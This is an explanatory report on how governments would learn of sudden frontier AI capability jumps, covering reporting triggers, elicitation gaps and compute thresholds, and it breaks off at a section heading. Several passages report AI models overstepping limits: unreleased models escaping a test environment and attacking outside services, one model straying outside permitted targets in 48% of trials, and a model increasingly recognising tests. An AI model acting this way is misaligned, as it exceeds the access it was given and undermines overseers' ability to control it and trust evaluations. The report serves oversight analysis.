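# How governments would learn of a sudden frontier AI capability jump

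## How news of a capability jump travels from a developer to a government

A capability jump is a large rise, within weeks or months, in what the best AI models can do in an area that matters to a state, beyond what officials expected. The area might be breaking into computer networks, designing pathogens, or AI research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. According to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since AISI began testing.

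Most frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, are private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nuclear technology came out of government laboratories and the early internet out of US defence research, so governments had their own staff involved. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers, argues that a handful of firms hold most of the expertise in AI and that the government is catching up. A government will therefore rarely discover a jump by itself. Someone has to tell it, or it has to find out by testing, spying or reading the news.

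A jump in capability and a jump in availability can happen at different times. A company's best internal model may improve sharply in March while the best model on sale stays the same until September. Officials who follow only released products would see no change for months and then a sudden jump, though the company's own staff may have watched the ability grow version by version. Availability can also jump when the frontier hasn't moved. If a company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of a system about as good as last winter's best, anyone with the hardware can use an ability that was previously behind a login and a set of filters. Early warning requires detecting the jump inside the company, although the jump in availability more often causes the damage.

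### From training run to copy

A model's life has roughly seven stages, though they overlap and some models skip a few.

News of a capability jump begins with a training run, in which the developer passes enormous amounts of data through a cluster of specialised chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model needs 10,000 or 100,000 of these chips. The engineers know the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations the run uses) and can see how well the model predicts text, but they have only a rough idea of what it will be able to do. Chip suppliers and data-centre operators know about the hardware, and a government knows about the run if it exceeds a compute threshold that requires the company to report it.

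During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and trains them further, for instance by having them practise tasks and rewarding success. A new capability can first appear in any of these versions, even if nobody was aiming for it. At that point, at most a small team knows, and they may know only that a score went up.

Companies deliberately look for new capabilities through internal evaluation. What they find depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to find out the most a model can do. If elicitation is weak, a company can have a dangerous model and sincerely believe it isn't dangerous. The results go to safety staff and executives, and occasionally to outsiders. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic,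 Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

The next stage is internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Employees use the model to write code and run experiments, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get. Hundreds of people may know what it can do. Outsiders can learn very little, because the usual sources of information about a product (user complaints, academic tests, press coverage and competitors' analysis) all depend on its release. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, let alone what those systems can do.

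This stage can last months. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, an essay on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research, Buck counts about seven months between the end of GPT-4's initial training and its release, and ten months of secrecy around o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Buck thinks competition has since pushed companies to release much faster, and estimates that working inside a frontier company now gives about two and a half months of foresight. This is one well-connected researcher's guess, though company staff gave similar ones, and an official without those contacts is presumably further behind.

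The gap could also widen again. A company confident of its lead has less reason to release a model quickly, particularly if the model is speeding up the company's own research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view on whether labs would release models capable of AI research in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected labs to keep them internal and a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described a middle course, in which the company keeps the strong model internal and sells cheaper models distilled from it. Officials would then see the cheaper models but not the capability jump in the internal one.

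Some developers now give a limited group access to a model before releasing it publicly, so that defenders get a head start. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which a public release gives both of them the new model and a limited release leaves the attacker one generation behind. With the paper's settings, a limited release lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.26. That reduction is useful but leaves most attacks in place, and it comes from a calibrated model rather than observed attacks. By this stage everyone knows that the system exists, and the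 selected testers also know roughly what it can do.

Once a model is public, foreign governments, criminals and academics can all start testing it on the same day. The full extent of its abilities may still take months to emerge. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in late July, describes attacks that the company's researchers found on two encryption-related algorithms using a model announced in April.

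The last stage is copying, when rivals reach the same level and some of them publish their weights. AISI found that the best openly available models trailed the closed frontier in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It had tested only two recent open models, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure of 6 to 7 months for October 2026. Once the weights are published, nobody can withdraw the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Running the model is also far easier than making it. Barnett notes that a single cluster of a few chips is enough. If someone steals the weights, this stage can come at any time after the model is made.

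### Five dates

Five dates are enough to describe how the news travels:

- T0: a model exists that has the capability.
- T1: the developer recognises it.
- T2: a government body hears of it.
- T3: officials who can act understand it.
- T4: large effects begin outside the developer.

The information lag (T3 − T0) and the warning time (T4 − T3) add up to T4 − T0, the interval between the capability's appearance and its first large effects. A government can therefore get more warning by shortening the lag, or somebody can push T4 back, for instance by delaying a release or guarding the weights better.

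These dates are less precise than the notation suggests. T0 usually has to be worked out in retrospect, because a model may have had an ability for months before anyone used the right tools to bring it out. Understanding (T3) develops gradually, and deciding whether an effect is "large" (T4) requires judgement. The dates are still useful because different people control the steps between them.

Halden, an invented company, has a new model that can find and exploit flaws in water plants' control software without human help. In the first case, Halden keeps the model's weights safe, and attackers get the ability only in August, when a rival publishes a comparable model. The second case is the same except that an intruder copies Halden's weights in late March.

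| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| T0: an intermediate version has the ability | 1 March | 1 March |
| T1: Halden's tests reveal it | 22 March | 22 March |
| T2: Halden briefs a government testing body | 9 April | 9 April |
| T3: senior officials understand it | 30 April | 30 April |
| T4: large attacks on water plants begin | 28 August | 16 April |
| Information lag (T3 − T0) | 60 days | 60 days |
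| Warning time (T4 − T3) | 120 days | −14 days |

In the second case warning time is negative, because the attacks start two weeks before the people who could have ordered a response understand what is happening. The testing body has already known for a week when the attacks start. Halden reported exactly as fast as in the first case, so an audit of its reporting would show no difference between the two cases.

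A legal deadline for reporting can shorten only the step from T1 to T2, which takes 18 of the 60 days here. If a law cut that step to three days, T3 would move to 15 April, and warning time in the second case would rise from minus 14 days to one. The other 42 days would not change. Half of them passed before Halden knew what it had, and half while the news moved up through the government.

Even when warning time is positive, it may be too short to cover the response. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and were "aggressively" speeding up the replacement of their own systems. They expect to finish in the first half of 2027. If two of the most technically able firms in the world may need six months, a country's water utilities would make little progress in the 120 days of Halden's better case.

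### What sets off a report

A reporting duty needs a trigger, which can be an input, an event or a finding. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list much the same things among the information governments should receive: details of current and upcoming training runs, safety incidents, and evidence of dangerous capabilities.

An input is something the developer uses to build a model, above all training compute. It is comparatively easy to measure, and a report based on it can reach the government before T0, while the model is still in training. Officials can learn from the report that something big is coming, but not what the model will do. They would also miss a jump that comes from better tools or cleverer training on a modest budget.

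An event is something that has gone wrong, such as a theft of weights or a model escaping its controls. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Events are concrete, which makes it easier to write laws about them, but a capability can exist for months without causing one, and the first event may be T4 itself. Whether a developer must report also depends on how the law defines an incident. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. IFP, a Washington think tank, judges that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

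A finding, meaning a discovery about what the model can do, is the trigger that best fits a capability jump. But it cannot operate before T1, and it relies on the developer to test thoroughly and report honestly. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access to an internal model cannot check what a company reports about it, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because a written record could later expose a false claim. That seems right about outright lies, but it is less reassuring about tests a company never runs. Charnock and colleagues also worry that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage companies from examining themselves too closely. This concern applies at least as much to capability tests that would set off a duty to report.

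Some reports are due on a fixed schedule rather than after a particular event. California requires a summary of risks from internal use every quarter, so a capability that appears the day after one filing may not be reported until the next one, three months later. Charnock and colleagues propose a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and acknowledge that "significant change" still needs a definition.

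### Channels and recipients

News of a capability jump can reach a government by several routes. Through training notices, the government learns that a large run is planned or under way. Incident reports describe what has gone wrong. In pre-deployment testing, government evaluators try the model themselves. In private briefings, a company tells officials what it has found, usually without being legally required to. Leaks and whistleblowers reveal what management has not passed on. Intelligence agencies watch foreign developers, who have no duty to tell another country anything.

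The main technical recipient in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles findings about encryption and network security. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does the testing. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and receives reports of serious incidents under EU law. California sends developers' reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and New York and Illinois have their own incident-reporting laws.

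Most of these bodies can bring about T2 but not T3. Kolt and colleagues say a recipient should have secure systems, technical competence, independence, and the legal authority and resources to respond. Few offices have all four. In August 2026, IFP was still recommending that CAISI get a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. American officials with the power to act sit elsewhere, for example on the "Super Intelligence Force", which includes the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A warning can still fail after it reaches the right officials. American analysts had detected evidence of the Communist build-up before the Tet Offensive of 1968, according to a Hoover Institution study of strategic surprise.

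The US government learned of the cryptography findings of December 2026 through private briefings. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, which prompted them to brief the government before telling the public. On 2 December the NSA called for faster encryption upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day it joined two other federal cyber offices in stating that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the matter was. Officials were not necessarily as unsure, since the government and the companies had been consulting on what to disclose and when. The companies are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long they took to tell the government.

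## What developers know about their own models

In the Halden example, the company takes three weeks to discover through testing what its model can do. Briefings, filings and leaks can't shorten that delay, because they depend on an employee having noticed something first. Government testers may spot what the company missed, but only after the company gives them the model. Several things can extend the delay to months.

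### Skills nobody trained for

Developers choose the tasks a model practises, but practice at one task often improves others. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. In a separate write-up, the company's security researchers said they had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the skill emerged as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, because someone who repairs a security flaw has to read the code closely, guess where it breaks and check the guess, and an attacker does the same before exploiting the flaw.

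DeepLearning.AI, an education company, wrote in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own. A company can avoid training a model to write attacks and still train it on many bug-fixing exercises and security manuals, and only Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

A skill that "emerged" may still have been expected. A company that makes a model better at programming can predict that it will get better at hacking too, without wanting or aiming for that. But the company may not measure the improvement. If it trains a model to write software, somebody checks the programming results every day, while a skill it didn't target gets measured only if somebody thought to write a test for it.

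### Tests for expected risks

Companies mostly write tests for the dangers they have already listed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Going by the risks it tabulates, eleven cover hacking in some form, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, and six cover automated AI research. None lists mathematical code-breaking, the ability behind the cryptography findings of December 2026, as a separate risk. A company could file it under hacking, but a hacking test made of vulnerable servers wouldn't measure it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses anyway, so companies can discover a skill their policies don't list, but doing so depends on curiosity and luck.

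Developers sometimes build a test only after an incident shows the need for it. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it strays outside the target it has permission to work on. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol strayed in 48% of cases when run without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Since the older model strayed in about half of all trials, OpenAI would have found the behaviour quickly if it had tested for it earlier. The evaluation measures a tendency rather than a skill, but developers can also miss a skill they haven't tested for.

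### The elicitation gap

Even a well-chosen test underestimates a model's capability if elicitation is weak. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got from a model and the best performance anyone could have got. Nobody knows that maximum, so researchers can only compare their results with results from the best method found so far, and the real gap may be larger than the one they measure.

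The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026. The games have no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. Humans can solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1% at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

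OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was "puzzled" when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the benchmark in the summer. The same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's staff read through its attempts and traced much of the model's confusion to the harness, the software around a model that determines what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

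OpenAI then ran the public games twice. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%. With its reasoning kept and its older history summarised instead of deleted, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had not retrained the model, and both changes were already standard settings in its products. It says a low public score had surprised it before for the same reason.

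ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair, The Decoder reported. That is a good reason to use a plain harness for ranking models, but such a harness may not show the most a model can do, which is what a government worried about misuse needs to know. In September, ARC Prize began publishing results both with and without company-specific settings, starting with *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

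Outsiders can also find more capability in a model than its official score suggests. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, reported raising the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness. Strands has a product to promote, and the two figures may cover different sets of games, but the increase is consistent with the other results. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the pairs of scores for the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

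| Model | Plain harness | Adapted harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% | Strands Agents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

The gap can be much wider than the best scores suggest. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. At the "low" level, the model scored 17.5% with the plain harness and 98.0% with the adapted one. More effort didn't reliably raise the plain-harness score, which was twice as high with reasoning switched off (35.2%) as at "low". A tester who used only the plain harness at "low" would have badly underrated the model. Underspending doesn't explain the gap, because the plain runs cost about $26,000 to $50,000 each, compared with about $17,000 to $23,000 for the adapted ones.

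Suppose that in November 2026 OpenAI had to tell a government how good GPT-6.2 Astra was at such games. It could truthfully report 70.3%, the score with the plain harness, and an official who knew the September figure would see a rise of about eight points. It could also truthfully report 100%, the score with the adapted harness, and the official would see a model that had mastered the test, with almost no change since September. The choice of harness also affects when the jump seems to have happened. Almost all of the rise with the plain harness came between July (7.8%) and September (62.7%), but with the adapted harness the July score was already close to the human average on the public games. Which developer seems to be ahead also depends on the harness, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the plain-harness ranking with 81.2%.

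OpenAI's adapted harness, the software around the model, contains no hints about the puzzles. It lets the model keep its notes and its train of thought, as paying customers' versions do. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher scores to this software. That is a reasonable complaint about marketing, but it matters less for security because attackers choose their own software.

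ARC-AGI-3 is probably an extreme case, though. Its games are long, and a model that loses its reasoning after every move will do very badly at any long task. A test of short questions would presumably show a much smaller gap, but breaking into a network is more like a long game than a short question. METR found that only seven of the twelve companies' policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during tests.

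### Gains after training

A developer's tests of a finished model, however thorough, can be out of date some months later, because there are ways to make a model more capable without retraining it. Barnett points to one of them, which is letting the model reason for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* gives an early example, in which OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark within the normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing. That is a modest gain for so much more computing, but a government or a rich criminal group might pay for it.

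Tools can be a cheaper way to raise a model's score. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with the ability to write and run code, and the model built its own tools for each game, including a maze solver to which it later added modules for combat and moving guards. The approach works for weaker models too. ARC Prize gave its mid-2026 prize to Tufa Labs, whose entry used a small open-source model that treated every game as a programming problem. By December, according to Faisal, Tufa Labs had won the full competition with 72.56%. The competition and the official ranking aren't strictly comparable, but that score is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's plain-harness result, and anybody can download the system and run it offline. This ought to worry officials who assume that only the largest companies can produce surprises.

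The results a developer reports at release depend on both the model and the methods for using it known at the time. If a customer later finds a better method, the model's capability rises, and the developer may be among the last to learn of it. To a government, this can look like a jump without a cause, because no company started a training run, passed a compute threshold or released a new model.

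### Scores that have reached the top

A benchmark stops measuring progress when models get nearly everything right. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about new models, compared its hacking scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench and from 30.3% to 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym. A company that had only ExploitBench would know that the new model was better but not by how much, and it could not use that test to detect any further improvement.

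When Anthropic assessed Mythos, it could not tell whether progress had nearly doubled in speed or quadrupled, which is a large difference in practice. The company tracks progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The Mythos results implied that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen for the start of the faster period. The estimate was even less certain because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos.

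Replacement tests take time to write. ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, about half a year after GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the current version with an adapted harness.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests.

### Looking for surprises

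Developers know about most of these problems. They anticipate a model's abilities mainly by testing intermediate versions during training and by forecasting from smaller models.

Testing during training shortens the time between T0 and T1, since a company that tests every month can't be much more than a month late in noticing a skill it tests for. METR found that nine of the twelve policies addressed when or how often to test, typically before release, during training and after release. OpenAI's policy also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the company's "critical" threshold, even if it plans no release, which would make little sense without tests at that stage. But testing more often doesn't fix flaws in the tests, and a monthly test that uses a harness with poor memory will give misleading results every month.

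Forecasting could in principle reveal a capability before T0. The developer trains a series of small models, plots their results against training compute and extends the curve. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict accurately how well it would predict text. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. But the report also describes a reasoning task on which models had been getting worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extending that curve would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse.

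A model can improve smoothly at each step of a task and still seem to gain the full skill suddenly. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the break-in in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times). At 95% per step it succeeds in about 8% of attempts, and at 99% in about 60%. A developer who tested only complete break-ins would see almost nothing for several versions and then an apparently new ability, even though success on single steps had climbed gradually. Real attacks are more forgiving, because a model can notice a mistake and try again, but the example suggests that developers should record partial progress as well as final success.

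Outsiders can't easily judge how well the forecasts work today, because companies publish a model's scores once it exists but rarely publish the predictions they made beforehand.

### Did they see it coming?

Developers can fairly reply that they usually foresee the general trend and that only particular skills surprise them. A government that listened to their broad forecasts, they argue, would therefore not be surprised in any way that mattered.

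Mythos supports the first half of the reply. AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance "was already rapidly improving". Two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' hacking tasks, and AISI had been making its tests harder since 2023 to keep up. OpenAI was also prepared. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was finishing a similar model that same week and planned to release it through its existing restricted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI must have expected to need such a programme when it set it up.

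The surprises on record are mostly about particular skills. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who found it "quite shocking" that GPT-6.2 Astra beat the previous trend on a benchmark of "research taste", roughly the ability to choose good experiments. The benchmark has critics, and some of its answers may have leaked to the model, so the result may be less surprising than it seemed. ARC Prize admits it was more clearly wrong in expecting models to keep needing more moves than people to solve its games. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels.

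The reply is weaker on timing. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, had guessed that a frontier model would master the third version in about a year, depending on how hard companies aimed for it. In a comment quoted on Hacker News, he wrote that it took six months, about twice as fast as he expected. Chollet doesn't work for a frontier developer, and his guess was hedged. It was also wrong only if results with the adapted harness count. With the plain harness, the test is still unsolved, and "about a year" may turn out to be right. Anthropic's range of 1.86 to 4.3 is better evidence because it comes from a developer's own measurements and shows that the speed of the trend can change as well as its level. A forecaster who correctly extended the old trend would still have expected Mythos too late.

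The developers' reply therefore seems right about the direction of progress, less reliable about dates, and of limited help with details. Officials differ in how much detail they need. A forecast that models' hacking skills will grow sharply within a year is enough for AISI to hire testers and build harder tests, and a developer could share it before the model exists. A water utility can do much less with that forecast, because its engineers need to know which control software the model can break into. The developer learns that only when somebody runs the right test on the right version of the model.

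## Training compute as an early signal

A report based on training compute can reach officials before T0 because the developer knows the figure in advance. Engineers who book 100,000 chips for a month have already calculated how much compute the training run will need, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Lawmakers also have practical reasons to prefer compute. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the state's definition of a frontier developer, using criteria reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. These include whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two. Chips are expensive, so companies plan their use carefully and log it, and no small firm will cross a high threshold by accident.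 Verification is harder because outsiders usually don't know a model's size or how much text it was trained on.

### The arithmetic

For the main training run, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

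Take a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens of training data:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run that uses between 10^25 and 10^26 operations is above the threshold in EU law but below the one in California's. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only the active parameters count when training compute is estimated from model size. A company could therefore advertise a model with eight times as many total parameters and still report the same compute.

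The second way to estimate compute starts from the hardware. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice, perhaps 40% of its theoretical maximum. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 operations after about 3 days and 10^26 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 29-day run costs about $140 million.

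The level of a threshold therefore affects when a report arrives. If the duty to report begins when the compute used passes the threshold, a developer using this cluster for a 29-day run would pass 10^25 on the third day. Even if it took the full two weeks that EU law allows for notice, officials would know by day 17. With a threshold of 10^26, the run would end before the duty began. A law can avoid this by covering planned runs. California's definition includes a developer that "intends to use" enough computing, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

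### Sixfold a year

A fixed threshold works best if a given amount of compute always buys about the same ability, and it doesn't. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. A developer can then match last year's performance with a sixth of the compute, thanks to better data, better model designs and better training methods. The time t, in years, until a tenth is enough follows from:

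6^t = 10, so t = ln 10 / ln 6 = 2.303 / 1.792 ≈ 1.29 years

That is a little over 15 months. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP in January would need only 10^25 by April of the following year. If the trend continued, the same performance would soon be within reach of much smaller clusters:

| Time since the first model | Compute needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
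| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 16 months |
| 24 months | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | 80 days |
| 36 months | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3 hours | 13 days |

The sixfold figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take more than three and a half years.

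But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and many improvements bring large gains only in big runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments would then understate progress at the frontier. By the same logic, a developer who shrinks a run loses some of the gains, so the bottom row of the table probably overstates what the owner of 1,000 chips could do.

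Defenders of a threshold can also point out that the table is about followers. The first developer to reach a new level of ability will probably use more compute than anyone before, and that first model is the one that matters for early warning. On this view, erosion mostly affects later copies, while the newest models keep growing and stay above the threshold. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reported an Epoch AI projection of around ten models at or above 10^26 by 2026.

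### Claude below the line

Anthropic's own figures weaken that argument. Its chief science officer disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that many of the models used far less than 10^26 FLOP, and reports Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above that threshold.

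The word "most" allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, a compute notice could still have preceded the jump in hacking ability in April. Nesov is guessing, and had earlier put the initial training of the smaller Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26. If those models were below 10^26, as Nesov now thinks likely, a careful outsider overestimated their compute by a factor of more than three, and an official without a filing from the company would do no better.

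One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer in California. Duties that apply to the company would then continue even if its later training runs fell below the threshold, but a notice required for each large run would miss those smaller runs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. With training efficiency improving sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress. If it took effect in January 2027, lawmakers would face the same problem again in spring 2028.

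### What counts as training

California counts the compute used in the first training run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (practising tasks for rewards) and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Anthropic's figures also include reinforcement learning, backslashN notes, so it's fair to compare them with the threshold.

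The formula C ≈ 6ND undercounts the compute used in this kind of practice. Writing each attempt takes two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes another six. If the example model wrote 5 × 10^12 tokens of attempts and learned from all of them, practice would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of its original compute. Attempts that the developer discards also use compute, but D doesn't include them. A developer can plan the amount of practice in advance but may continue for as long as the scores keep rising, so a model could finish its main run well below a threshold and cross it weeks later.

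In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose the example model is the teacher for a student with 2 × 10^10 parameters, trained on 5 × 10^12 tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used to train the teacher. According to Orrick, California counts only computing applied to the model itself, so the teacher's training presumably doesn't count towards the student's total. The EU AI Act's preamble also lists synthetic data generation among the computing to be counted. Generating the student's training tokens would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would still leave the student well below 10^25.

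This matters less when one company owns both models, because training the teacher may already have triggered a report. But when a company distils a rival's model from another country through ordinary paid access, the student and its new owner may go unreported to any government.

Training thresholds also leave out the computing that customers use when they run a finished model. If a customer had the example model write a billion tokens about one problem, that would take 4 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/60,000 of its training compute. Yet extra reasoning can raise a model's ability, as it did for o3. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes in a footnote that the exchange rate between training compute and running compute could differ from task to task, so lawmakers can't simply add the two amounts together.

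### Clusters and cloud customers

The hardware gives an even earlier signal, because the owner of a site for 100,000 chips has to arrange a building and a large power supply long before training starts. The US order that used the 10^26 threshold also called for owners to report clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The example cluster would just reach that figure if its chips ran at full speed.

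Officials would learn from a cluster report who could train a large model and where, but not whether anyone was training one. The same chips could run models for paying customers all year, or train a model using 10^26 operations one month and run thousands of small experiments the next. Cluster reports are therefore most useful for identifying companies to question, and for noticing when a company that claims to train only small models has built far more capacity than it needs.

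Many developers rent their chips, so a government could also ask the companies they rent from. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to have procedures for customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, according to LegiPlex's summary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties only on developers. Under those laws, the regulator therefore depends on the developer's own count of its training compute.

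A cloud company's records would be a useful second source, because the company bills by the hour and has no reason to understate its sales. But it may be unable to distinguish training from ordinary use, and a customer can split a project among several providers. The largest developers increasingly own their clusters, so they would be reporting on themselves. A customer check based on "enough to train a covered model" also becomes less useful as the threshold does. If 1,000 chips really were enough after three years, a provider would have to question a great many customers.

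### A cheap first filter

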